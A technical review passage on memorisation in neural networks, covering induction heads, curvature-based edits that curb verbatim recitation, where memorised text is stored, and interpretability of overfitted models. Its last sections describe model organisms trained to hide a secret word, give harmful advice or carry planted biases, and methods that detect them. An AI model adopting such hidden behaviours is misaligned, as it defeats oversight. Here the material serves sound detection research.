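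Linear regression cannot explain why copying suffers more than other abilities. Memorising text might still compete with induction for particular attention heads, even when the model as a whole has spare capacity. In the two-layer model that failed to copy, Hernandez and colleagues thought a head following simpler, fixed rules had replaced the induction head. They investigated whether the induction head had weakened or other heads were interfering with it, but found no clear evidence of either.

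Their experiment shows that repetition caused the damage, because the control models differed only in their data. The researchers did not measure whether memorisation took parameters away from induction heads, and left that question to future work. Chudnovsky and colleagues did not examine induction heads, so their replication supports only the result about overall loss.

### Competition during training

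When a small transformer could either memorise answers or find them in the current sequence, the speed of learning can matter more than capacity, as with modular division. In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) trained a network on sequences of items, each with one of two labels. The network could memorise every item's label or find the right label earlier in the sequence. It memorised the labels when the training set had far fewer than about 10,000 items and learned to use the sequence when the set had far more.

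Memorising more items took longer, which gave the general method time to develop first. If memorisation finished first, it left almost no error for the network to learn the general method from. Lack of room did not cause the change, because the part of the network that memorised could store at least 50,000 labels.

This mechanism alone probably cannot explain the damage in language models. A model that memorised the repeated text would no longer need copying to predict it, but that text was only 3 per cent of the tokens in the clearest case. Copying would still help the model predict the other 97 per cent.

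Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied induction heads more directly, using sequences generated from a fixed set of random tables. Each table gave the probability of every possible next symbol given the current one. A two-layer transformer could either memorise the tables and identify which one had produced the sequence, or use an induction head to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself, which also works for new tables.

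With fewer than about 94 tables, the network memorised them without first developing an induction head. Slowing the learning of the induction circuit roughly doubled this threshold. That change left the network's design untouched, so its capacity cannot explain the increase. Making memorisation easier by giving a later layer the identity of the table in use raised the threshold about tenfold.

With more than 94 tables, the induction head developed first, but memorisation could still replace it later. When this happened, the second attention layer stopped matching particular symbols and began averaging information across the whole sequence. A component that had performed a general computation was now used for memorisation.

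The researchers estimate by extrapolation that the replacement stops at about 7,000 tables, when the network can no longer store them reliably. Limited capacity would therefore preserve the induction head in this task, whereas in the explanation for language models it causes the damage.

Repetition can also help induction heads form. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on sequences of paired tokens, each ending with a token whose partner the network had to find. Showing the relevant pair several times within a sequence made this ability appear up to four times sooner. Asking about certain tokens more often across the training set made it appear up to twice as soon. Both results held on test sequences without repetition, but too much repetition led to strategies that failed on those sequences, such as choosing the most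 frequent answer.

The results are compatible because the two experiments repeated different things. In the paired-token task, the network still had to find the answer in the current sequence, so repetition gave it more practice at this. In the language-model experiments, whole passages recurred with the same continuations, which a model could store in its weights.

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) defines two properties of text that help to separate these cases. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the text, and reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. If four of the ten tokens in a sequence are repeats and two of those four are followed by the same token as before, the frequency is 0.4 and the reliability is 0.5. Repeating a pair of tokens within a sequence can raise both values,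 but adding another copy of a whole document to the training data does not change that document's values.

Researchers can also influence induction heads through the training data without repeating whole documents. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes work by Wang and Murfet in which changing the weight of selected tokens sped up, delayed or prevented the formation of induction heads in a language model with 3 million parameters. If giving extra weight to tokens that copying helps predict restored the induction heads in a model trained on repeated text, a lack of capacity could not fully explain why repetition damages them.

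## Where in a language model is memorised text stored?

Researchers have not found a separate part of an ordinary language model that holds its memorised text. Reciting a passage seems to rely partly on directions in the weights that few other inputs use, and partly on mechanisms that the model uses for all text. Removing the rarely used directions stops most recitation, but it also damages arithmetic and factual recall, and the text may still be stored in the model.

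### Testing for verbatim memorisation

Researchers usually test for memorisation by giving a model the start of a passage from its training data and checking whether it continues the passage exactly. The model picks its most probable token at every step, so its output isn't random. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* calls a passage of n tokens (n, k)-memorised if the model, given the first k tokens, produces the other n − k without an error. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, prompted with 64 tokens and checked the next 48. They also counted loose matches, in which changing at most a quarter of the tokens would restore the original text.

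A model can continue a passage correctly without having memorised it. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, examined passages that a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model recited although they seemed very rare in its training data. More than half followed a template whose variable parts were usually already in the prompt. Others continued an obvious pattern, such as a numbered sequence, or were variants of more common text. Reciting a long passage normally requires repetition in training, since the model could recite at most about 12 tokens of a new passage it had seen once in a batch of 128, and fewer with larger batches.

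The test can also miss memorised text, because a different prompt might have produced it. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative test that counts a text as memorised if some prompt much shorter than the text produces it. The length limit is needed because, as Morris and colleagues pointed out, a model can be prompted to produce almost any output.

### Why memorised directions look flat on average

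Loss curvature measures how sharply the loss changes when the weights move in a given direction. Near a minimum, moving the weights a distance δ in a direction with curvature c raises the loss by about ½cδ².

The loss tends to have high curvature around individual memorised examples. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2024), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, found the highest curvature around mislabelled and unusual images, and their curvature scores closely matched Feldman and Zhang's memorisation scores. They varied the image instead of the weights, but the intuition in both cases is that if a network gets an example right only through very precise settings, a small change makes the answer wrong.

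Merullo and colleagues nevertheless linked memorised text to the directions with the lowest curvature. The findings are compatible because Merullo and colleagues averaged the curvature over many examples. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 passages and has memorised one of them using a direction that no other passage uses, while all 1,000 passages use a second, shared direction.

| | Private direction | Shared direction |
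| --- | --- | --- |
| Curvature for the memorised passage | 100 | 1 |
| Curvature for each other passage | 0 | 1 |
| Average curvature | 0.1 | 1 |
| Rise in the memorised passage's loss if the weights move by 0.2 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Rise in the average loss if the weights move by 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.02 |

For the memorised passage, the private direction is a hundred times more curved than the shared direction, but on average it is ten times flatter. Every passage adds to the curvature of the shared direction, whereas memorising more passages adds more private directions without making any of them more curved.

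The curvature falls further when the model is confident in the correct token. The curvature of the loss with respect to that token's score is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives the token. This is 0.25 when p = 0.5 but only about 0.001 when p = 0.999, so a passage that the model reproduces with near certainty adds very little to the curvature.

A flat direction matters to few examples, but it does not necessarily store a memorised passage. A general skill that only one passage in a thousand requires would look just as flat.

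### Splitting a weight matrix into components

A full table of curvatures compares every weight with every other weight. For a matrix with 4,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, it would have 1.6 quadrillion entries. Merullo and colleagues use a standard approximation called K-FAC, which needs only two much smaller tables:

A = average of aaᵀ and G = average of ggᵀ

Here, a is the list of activations that enter the matrix, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's outputs. A describes which input patterns are common and strong, and G describes which changes in the output affect the loss most. The researchers collected both from about 20 million tokens of text. To calculate the gradients, they sampled each next token from the model's own predictions.

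Let v₁, v₂, … be the eigenvectors of A, with eigenvalues μ₁, μ₂, …, and let u₁, u₂, … be the eigenvectors of G, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …. The weight matrix W is then a sum of simple components:

W = Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

Each component responds to the input pattern vⱼ by changing the output along uᵢ. Its estimated curvature is λᵢμⱼ. The edit keeps the components with the highest curvature until their curvatures add up to at least a chosen share of the total, and sets the rest to zero. If the eigenvalues are 3 and 1 for G and 2 and 1 for A, the four components have curvatures of 6, 3, 2 and 1. To keep at least 60 per cent of the total of 12, the edit retains the components with curvatures 6 and 3 and removes the other two.

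K-FAC treats each matrix separately and assumes that activations and gradients are independent. *Under the Influence* (2026) explains that, because of this assumption, the products λᵢμⱼ only approximate the true eigenvalues. Merullo and colleagues also warn that estimates for the flattest directions may be numerically unreliable, though they do not think this affects the edit.

### What happens to recitation

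Merullo and colleagues tested OLMo-2 7B, a language model whose training data are public. Before editing the model, they measured how strong its activations were along directions of different curvature. At the input to one late layer, activations from memorised text were 23 per cent stronger than those from other text along the flattest half of the directions, while activations from the other text were 26 per cent stronger along the most curved tenth.

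They then edited three of the model's 32 layers. In each layer, they kept 60 per cent of the curvature in two of the matrices in the MLP block, the part that processes each token separately. They tested the edited model on memorised training passages and on 512 historical quotations, which the model had also memorised but which they had not used to design the edit.

The table includes two other edits. BalancedSubnet is given a list of passages to forget and learns which individual weights to switch off. Singular value decomposition (SVD) ranks the parts of a matrix by size, without using the data or the loss. Perplexity, measured here on ordinary text, is the exponential of the loss per token, so lower is better.

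| Edit | Training passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Remove low-curvature components | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| Remove small SVD components | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

The quotations are the more important test. BalancedSubnet mostly suppressed the kind of text it had trained on, while the curvature edit also stopped most recitation of text it had not targeted. The researchers still needed some known memorised passages to choose which layers to edit.

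The rise in perplexity is considerable. It corresponds to about 0.18 more loss per token, close to the difference of 0.2 that Hernandez and colleagues estimated between models with 800 million and 400 million parameters.

SVD did almost as well as curvature on this model, so these results are only weak evidence that curvature itself matters. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a matrix's largest SVD components may align with the most common input patterns, but they did not test this directly. Curvature had a clearer advantage in a model with 1 billion parameters, which still recited 27.7 per cent of the quotations after the curvature edit and 39.6 per cent after the SVD edit.

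Measuring exact recitation also exaggerates how much an edit has removed, because one wrong token makes the whole passage count as a failure. A model that gets each token right 93 per cent of the time, when the preceding tokens are correct, would recite only about 3 per cent of 48-token passages. For the quotations, which the researchers tested on their last eight tokens, a score of 16 per cent corresponds to about 80 per cent per token. These estimates assume that errors are equally likely at every token, but they show that a model can recite almost no passages exactly and still retain much of the information.

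The edit worked better in a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The researchers trained one with 86 million parameters on ImageNet after giving 10 per cent of the images random labels. Keeping 75 per cent of the curvature in the first and last MLP blocks had these effects:

| Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Randomly labelled images given their memorised label | 81.6% | 3.5% |
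| Randomly labelled images given their true label | 10.5% | 66.5% |
| Accuracy on new images | 67.0% | 71.7% |

The network had evidently learned enough to classify most of the mislabelled images correctly, but the memorised labels had overridden what it had learned. A network trained without random labels reached 77.2 per cent on new images, so the edit recovered almost half of the accuracy lost to the random labels.

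### From logic to arithmetic

Removing the same components from OLMo-2 7B affected some abilities much more than others. The table shows how much of its original accuracy the model kept.

| Task | Accuracy kept |
| --- | --- |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Open-book questions, with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Closed-book questions, answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
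| Exact recitation | 3–16% |

On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy fell from 78.0 to 64.8 per cent when the model answered from memory, but only from 76.0 to 72.0 per cent when it could read a relevant article. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78 per cent of its original value for questions about companies' chief executives, but barely changed for questions about countries' largest cities. This fits the averaging explanation, since few passages use any particular rare fact.

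In one word problem, the edited model used the same words as the original model to work out correctly that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but then added these up to 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model might have memorised the answers to common sums, or that it might need rarely used directions to calculate precisely. They warn that low-curvature directions could contain precise and sophisticated structure instead of memorised answers.

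The modular addition circuit that Nanda and colleagues found shows why this caution is necessary. It uses a general method, but a similar circuit in a language model would be active only when there were numbers to add. Averaged over ordinary text, it could look as flat as a memorised passage.

The good scores on logic also need careful interpretation. Accuracy on Boolean expressions, such as "False or not True", rose from 76.4 to 81.2 per cent. But in the paper's own example of improved reasoning, the edited model got the order of operations wrong, evaluated part of the expression incorrectly and still reached the right answer.

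### Does the separation appear in other networks?

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tested the averaging argument in networks small enough to calculate each layer's curvature without K-FAC. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 plus 500 images of random noise with random labels. When they kept only the 45 most curved directions in the first layer, the network classified photographs almost as well as before but got fewer than 30 per cent of the noise images right. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as they kept more directions, so this kind of edit could not reduce accuracy on the noise images without also reducing it on the photographs.

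The separation also depended on which data the researchers used to measure curvature. In another network, trained on photographs of which 10 per cent had wrong labels, the most curved directions across the whole network favoured the true labels when curvature was measured only on correctly labelled images. When the researchers used a sample of the full training set instead, the separation held only within individual layers. This is a practical problem because nobody has a list of the correctly labelled examples in a real training set.

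The averaging argument explains only part of this. In the first layer, noise images contributed mainly to the flattest directions, as the argument predicts. But wrongly labelled photographs contributed in the same proportion across the spectrum, even though keeping the most curved directions still partly separated them from the others.

Bernstein and colleagues also solved a linear model that shows when such an edit should help. Each input has r informative features and d random "barcode" features, which the model uses to fit wrong labels, like the fingerprints in benign overfitting. Deleting the barcode weights afterwards reduces the error on new inputs by

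σ² · d / (n − r − d − 1)

where n is the number of training examples and σ² is the total variance of the label noise. With 200 barcode features and n − r = 800, the reduction is about a third of that variance.

In practice, someone editing a model can't tell which features are barcodes and has to remove the directions with low variance. An informative feature becomes hard to distinguish from the barcodes when its variance is less than 1 + √(d/(n − r)) times the variance of the barcodes, which is 1.5 times in this example. Removing the low-variance directions then removes useful information along with the stored errors, and this is probably what happens to rare facts in a language model.

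### Recitation uses general machinery

Huang and colleagues were more pessimistic about separating memorised text. They continued training two copies of the same Pythia model on almost identical data, but added new passages, repeated many times, to only one copy's data. The other copy served as a control.

Models at later stages of training memorised longer stretches of these passages, and they usually memorised ordinary text better than the same tokens in random order. Better models seem to fill in part of the text using what they have learned about language. If they only stored each passage under a unique label, shuffled passages should have been at least as easy to memorise.

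To test whether the prompt triggered the whole passage, the researchers replaced the prompt's activations with activations from unrelated text, one token and layer at a time. If it did, every recited token should have depended on at least one of the replaced activations. Many did not. For instance, a closing bracket depended on the opening bracket. The control model, which had never seen the passages, correctly predicted about a quarter of the recited tokens.

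For the remaining tokens, they transferred activations from the model that had memorised the passages into the control. For example, the control might produce the memorised next token in 10 per cent of cases without transfer through a particular block, in 40 per cent when it receives the block's output and in 28 per cent when it receives only the block's input. The control's own weights would then account for (28 − 10)/(40 − 10), or 60 per cent, of the block's effect. In a 160-million-parameter model, the actual figure was above 50 per cent for most blocks but only about 30 per cent for a few in the lower layers, which probably contain more of the information specific to the passages.

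These results show that recitation uses general machinery, but the information about a passage must still be somewhere in the weights, because the control could not recite it. The transferred activations already carried that information, so the general machinery could process it without storing it. Transfers into a single block almost never produced four correct tokens in a row, so no one block was enough for a whole passage.

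Attempts to find more precise locations have produced different results. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), Maini, Mozer and colleagues often traced a memorised image to about five neurons or channels, spread over various layers of an image classifier. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) summarises language-model research that found other locations. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024) linked recitation in GPT-Neo 125M, a small model, to one attention head in a lower layer, while other researchers reduced recitation by switching off attention blocks in the highest layers.

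Studies may disagree about where memorised text is stored because they use different definitions and experimental set-ups, according to *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024). Even accurately locating a memorised passage may not separate it from others. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) describes benchmark tests in which removing the neurons responsible for one memorised sequence often affected others.

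### Training a model to keep memorised text separate

How much removing memorised text harms a model's general performance also depends on the kind of text. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, trained models on 20,000 simple stories plus 100 sequences repeated 128 times. In one model the repeated sequences were ordinary stories, and in another they included random tokens. Removing the neurons most associated with the repeated sequences harmed general performance more when the sequences were ordinary stories. The theory of separate directions for rules and exceptions concerns arbitrary facts, which resemble the random tokens more than the stories.

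Ghosal and colleagues give a reason for the difference. In a simplified linear model, they prove that gradient descent does not reach a solution that keeps memorised text in separate directions. This is because training favours small weights, and reusing existing language features requires smaller weights than storing the text separately.

Forcing a model to store memorised text in separate neurons during training did not work well. When repeated sequences could update only the memorisation neurons and all other text could update only the general neurons, the model learned more slowly, because the general neurons could not learn from the repeated text. Removing the memorisation neurons also harmed predictions on new text, because the general neurons had learned to work with them.

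An alternative method, called memorization sinks, trains 70 per cent of the neurons in each MLP block on every sequence. The remaining neurons are the sinks, and each sequence's identification number determines a fixed selection of them to switch on. In ordinary training, a model partly forgets a repeated passage while it trains on other text, then relearns it in all its weights at the next repeat. Each sink is active for fewer sequences, so it forgets less and leaves less for the shared neurons to relearn. Patterns common to many sequences still accumulate in the shared neurons.

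After training, the researchers deleted all the sinks. The loss on the repeated stories rose from near zero to about 66 per cent of the loss of a model that had not memorised them, while performance on new stories stayed close to that of a model trained normally. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained mostly on web text, deleting the sinks closed at least half the gap in loss between repeated and new stories.

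Some memorised text therefore remained in the shared neurons. The method also needs every copy of a passage to have the same identification number. It tolerated errors in 10 per cent of these numbers but worked much less well when half were wrong. The researchers did not test whether a determined user could still extract the passages.

### What an edit can show about storage

Stopping a model from reciting a passage is easier than removing the passage from its weights. The method in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* adjusts the activations at selected tokens while the model runs, leaving the weights and everything stored in them unchanged. It cut recitation by Pythia-6.9B from 89.3 to 7.0 per cent, but perplexity rose from 19.5 to 29.2.

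Editing the weights can also leave traces of memorised text. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a weight edit made a model far less likely to recite memorised passages than it had been before learning them. Yet a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, still detected memorisation as well as it had before the edit. Huang and colleagues found that slightly changing the prompts raised complete recitation from 22 to 56 per cent in models that had supposedly unlearned the text. The curvature edit was more robust, but similar prompt changes still raised the average length of recited text from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have removed the memories completely, and they expect that further training could bring some back.

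If an edit stops a model from reciting a passage, the model needed the removed components to recite it. Those components might contain the text, or they might only help the model recognise the prompt or retrieve the next token. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, which explains research that Merullo and colleagues did at the company, proposes that memories share a region of the curvature spectrum but not necessarily a layer. This is reasonable if "region" means a large set of rarely used directions that the model also uses for arithmetic and rare facts. The proposal does not imply that each passage has its own removable part.

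Low-curvature directions can hold new information. *CrispEdit* (2026) and *CurvDelta* (2026) confine changes to these directions so that a model can learn something new with little effect on its other abilities. To test whether ordinary training stores passages there, researchers could use Huang and colleagues' pairs of models. They could subtract the control's weights from those of the model that memorised the passages, then add only the low-curvature part of the difference to the control. If the control then recited the passages, that part would contain the information the control had lacked. If it did not, the low-curvature part might still be necessary for recitation but would not be sufficient, and some of the information would have to be elsewhere.

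## Are overfitted networks harder or easier to interpret?

Networks that have memorised many unrelated examples are usually harder to interpret, because they contain fewer general features. But language models fine-tuned on one narrow topic can be unusually easy to interpret, because the topic affects their activations even when they process unrelated text. Researchers describe both as overfitting, although fine-tuning can have this effect even if the model memorises no particular example.

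### Varied data and readable features

In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues studied a network that plays CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps past saws, enemies and lava to reach a coin. A program generates the levels at random, so researchers can train the network on as many different levels as they like. At each step, the network chooses an action and estimates its chance of reaching the coin.

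The researchers looked for directions in the network's activations that affected this estimate and examined which parts of the screen activated them. In the third of five convolutional layers, many directions corresponded to objects such as coins, saws and enemies moving left. When they edited the weights to remove the saw direction, the share of levels the network lost to saws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, while losses to enemies hardly changed. Making the saws invisible raised that share to 32 per cent, so the network must have had other ways of detecting saws.

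CoinRun levels differ in how the objects are laid out, but the images of the objects and the rules of the game hardly vary. The layers that seemed to handle the images and rules were much harder to interpret. The early ones, for example, appeared to have memorised particular arrangements of colours. Hilton and colleagues therefore proposed the diversity hypothesis, that a network tends to develop interpretable features at a given level of abstraction, such as that of objects, if and only if its training data vary enough at that level. Without variety, features that work only on the training data reduce the loss just as well as general ones. The researchers do not expect variety always to be enough, because a feature also has to be useful for the task.

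They tested the hypothesis by training networks on fixed sets of levels, two for each set size. Two researchers then rated eight features from each network without seeing how many levels it had trained on. The table shows the average results for each set size.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% |
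| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% |

Every network completed more than 99 per cent of its training levels, so the differences in the middle column reflect generalisation. Interpretability and generalisation both improved overall with more training levels, but between 100 and 1,000 levels the networks became better at new levels while their features became no easier to interpret.

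The ratings are noisy, ranging from 4 to 53 per cent for the networks trained on 100 levels. The raters could also sometimes guess the size of the training set, because a network that has memorised a level gives a smoothly rising estimate of success. The researchers stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which could have exaggerated it. They consider the hypothesis "highly unproven" and leave open whether a large enough network could develop interpretable features through double descent even without varied data.

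A further problem is that features counted as interpretable only if their effects made sense for the game, so those that responded to background objects scored badly. But a network trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each level lasts, using background objects to track its progress. This explains the network's behaviour fairly clearly, even though the features failed the test. The experiment is good evidence that features meaningful to a player become rare when there are few training levels, but weaker evidence that the features replacing them can't be understood.

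### More parts that matter

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, trained image classifiers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with varying shares of random labels. They then switched off units in random order and measured accuracy on the training images. Networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on true labels. Adding random noise to all the units had a similar effect, so the result did not depend on disrupting units individually.

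The same difference appeared without random labels. Among 200 networks with the same design, all trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, the five that generalised worst were more fragile than the five that generalised best. A network trained on MNIST began to grow more fragile when its test loss and training loss separated.

Morcos and colleagues describe this as greater reliance on single directions. Their explanation is that arbitrary labels take more information to describe than a general pattern does, so a memorising network uses more of its available directions, and removing any of them is more likely to cause errors. The phrase does not mean that the network keeps each piece of information in one place. Someone trying to explain the network has more parts to account for, but the researchers did not test whether people could understand those parts.

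They found that the units easiest to label are not necessarily important. They gave each unit a selectivity score, which is 1 if the unit responds to only one class and 0 if it responds equally to all classes. In the MNIST network, a unit's selectivity was almost unrelated to the damage from removing it, with a correlation of 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks the correlation was −0.428, so removing highly selective units tended to do less damage. These networks were trained on true labels, so the finding also applies to networks that generalise.

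### A lookup with no steps to find

The *Fact Finding* series (2023), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives a reason some memorised information may be impossible to interpret in the usual way. The team studied how Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, recalls which sports 1,500 athletes play. They traced this recall to five MLP layers containing about 50,000 neurons, but could not explain how those neurons produce the right answers.

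They then asked what an explanation would have to contain. Mechanistic interpretability usually breaks a computation into steps with meaningful intermediate results, such as the angles in the modular addition circuit. The team distinguished two kinds of feature that could serve as these results. A microfeature, such as "is Michael Jordan", applies to one example or a few closely related ones. A macrofeature, such as "has the first name George", applies to many examples.

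In a pure memorisation task, examples already seen don't help predict the answers to new ones. No macrofeature of the input can therefore help predict the answer, because it would also help with new examples. The network's intermediate results must then be either irrelevant macrofeatures or arbitrary mixtures of microfeatures.

A small invented lookup table illustrates such mixtures. Suppose three groups of neurons each add a number to a score, and the network answers "tennis" if the total is positive and "golf" if it is negative.

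| Athlete | Sport | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adams | Tennis | 3 | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| Baker | Golf | 1 | −4 | 1 | −2 |
| Clark | Golf | −2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Davis | Tennis | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The network gets all four right. Group 1 raises the score for Adams and Baker and lowers it for Clark and Davis, but neither pair has anything in common that would explain this. Describing the group as "3 for Adams, 1 for Baker, −2 for Clark and −1 for Davis" is accurate but only repeats the column. Many other sets of numbers would give the same answers, and none would help to predict the sport of a fifth athlete.

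A researcher could also describe a generalising network by listing each neuron's output for every image in a collection. But if one neuron responds to vertical edges, the researcher can replace its list with the phrase "vertical edge" and use that to predict the neuron's response to new images. According to the team, neurons that perform a pure lookup have no such shorter description.

Few real tasks are this pure. English plurals and past tenses follow rules with exceptions, and an athlete's surname gives some information about which sport they play, perhaps because surnames reflect where people come from. The team calls such tasks memorisation with rules of thumb, and expects the rules, but not the exceptions, to be interpretable.

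The argument is also compatible with understanding how a network organises its storage. The toy network's stored examples formed clean polygons, and a short derivation explains how it could retrieve each one, even though the examples shared no useful pattern. Language models also have some organisation of this kind. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that models recall a fact by adding up contributions from several independent mechanisms, which all favour the correct answer. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* proves that a small transformer can store facts in associative memories, which are weight matrices that map each stored input to its answer. Explanations like these describe how facts are stored, but not why Adams should be a tennis player, and the network may contain no such reason.

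### Sharp bends and stranded facts

Training on random labels also changes the shape of a network's internal representations. Bathula, in *On the Geometry of Memorization*, measured how irregularly these representations change as the input changes. The total irregularity was large for both random and meaningful labels, but it was spread smoothly across the representation with meaningful labels and concentrated in a few sharp spikes with random ones. An interpretation based on typical inputs might therefore fail near a memorised example, although Bathula's measurements do not test this.

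Another difficulty is that a model may contain a fact without being able to use it. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six language models (trained them further) on facts from biomedical and academic databases. For example, a model might learn that the embryo expresses a certain gene and that a certain drug targets this gene. The researchers then tested whether the model could combine the two facts by asking which drug targets a gene that the embryo expresses.

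The models recalled more than 97 per cent of the individual facts but answered only 5 to 18 per cent of the combined questions. To find out why, Dai and colleagues copied the activations for the first item, such as "embryo", from one layer into another while the model processed the same question. With the best choice of layers, accuracy rose to between 18 and 54 per cent, a 2.2- to 6.2-fold increase depending on the model and database.

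Copying added no new information, so the model must already have had at least some of what it needed. Dai and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning stored the facts in layers where the model's existing reasoning circuits could not use them. Once the model could recall a fact, its loss was close to zero, so training made almost no further updates that could have moved the information. The large gains from copying are an upper limit, because the researchers chose the layers that worked best. A more practical training method, which makes a middle layer's representation resemble a later one's, improved accuracy on combined questions in all four models tested. It used one fixed pair of layers for each model and needed no copying afterwards.

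To explain a model's behaviour, a researcher who finds a memorised fact in its activations therefore also needs to know whether later computations use that fact. But the intervention succeeded because the stored information was accessible, so memorisation did not make the models completely opaque.

### Reading the subject of fine-tuning

Some fine-tuned models are easy to interpret. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) could often identify what a model had been trained on from how it processed unrelated text. They studied 33 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known unusual property. Twenty had learned false facts, for example about how to bake cakes, from invented documents. The others gave harmful advice, hid a secret word or had developed a preference for cats after training on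 lists of numbers.

The method compares the fine-tuned model with the original:

1. Run both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and record the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences over all samples for each of the five positions.
3. Decode each average difference into words. One way is to insert it into a prompt designed to make the model repeat a word, and see which words the model produces.
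4. Steer the fine-tuned model by adding a scaled-up copy of the difference to its activations while it answers ordinary questions.

Both models read the same text, so most of the information about any particular text cancels out, and the average reflects what fine-tuning has added to the activations in general. For the model fine-tuned to express a love of cats, the decoded words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered this model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a "cozy cat coffee".

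To avoid relying on their own judgement, Minder and colleagues gave the decoded words and steered answers to an investigating agent based on GPT-5. The agent had to describe the purpose of the fine-tuning and could also query both models a limited number of times. A comparison agent could query the models and see ordinary answers, but had no information about activations. Another model graded each description from 1 to 5. A score of 2 generally meant the agent had found the broad subject, while 4 or more required specific details.

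| Agent | Questions allowed | Scored at least 2 | Scored at least 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Without activation differences | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The percentages are shares of the model organisms. The activation differences were clearly more useful than asking many extra questions, though they usually revealed what the training was about, but not its details.

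Similar traces appear in the models' outputs. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that the original and fine-tuned models give to possible next tokens on unrelated text, and collects the tokens that fine-tuning made more likely, without needing access to activations. In models with deliberately added biases, *Diff Mining* identified more than a third of the biases without using questions that targeted them.

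### Is the trace a form of overfitting?

Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting leads a fine-tuned model to represent its training topic even when it processes unrelated text. If every fine-tuning document is about cakes, the model can reduce its loss by representing cakes all the time.

They tested this by removing the trace, replacing the fine-tuned model's activations along the direction of the average difference with those of the original model. This increased the loss on the fine-tuning documents in all three models. On ordinary text, it reduced the loss of a Qwen model and a Llama model, so the trace had been making their predictions worse. The loss of a Gemma model rose slightly, but replacing activations along other directions had a similar effect, so that result is inconclusive.

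The trace is therefore useful for the fine-tuning data and harmful elsewhere. But constantly representing cakes would also help with a new document about cakes, so the trace is not overfitting in the usual sense. It is closer to a generalising feature of a very narrow source than to a data-point feature. Minder and colleagues compared fine-tuning documents with ordinary web text, which cannot show whether the model also memorised individual documents. Comparing the training documents with unseen ones about the same false facts could show this.

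If this explanation is right, more varied training data should weaken the trace. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 documents about false facts and added different amounts of ordinary web text. Adding one ordinary sample for every ten documents already reduced the trace substantially. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. With twice as much ordinary text, steering had almost no detectable effect, although the decoded words from the Qwen model still contained some clues.

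Part of this reduction may just reflect a weaker effect of fine-tuning. The Llama model lost its trace after the smallest addition of ordinary text, but it also learned the false facts less well. The other models also learned them less well, but to a much smaller degree.

Fine-tuning a model to hold general conversations left little or no readable trace, and training on a somewhat wider subject area left a weaker trace than narrow fine-tuning did. The narrow trace remained visible even when the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with a version from before its conversational training, where the difference included the effects of both kinds of training.

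### When the test is too easy

Researchers test interpretability methods on model organisms because they know what the methods should find. Minder and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning may make these tests too easy. A harmful tendency that develops during varied training might affect activations only in certain situations, so a method that works by detecting a constant signal, such as one about cakes, could miss it.

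Later training often easily reverses the effects of narrow fine-tuning, which may be another way it differs from ordinary training. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* links this reversibility to loss curvature that increases with the share of fine-tuning data in the mixture.

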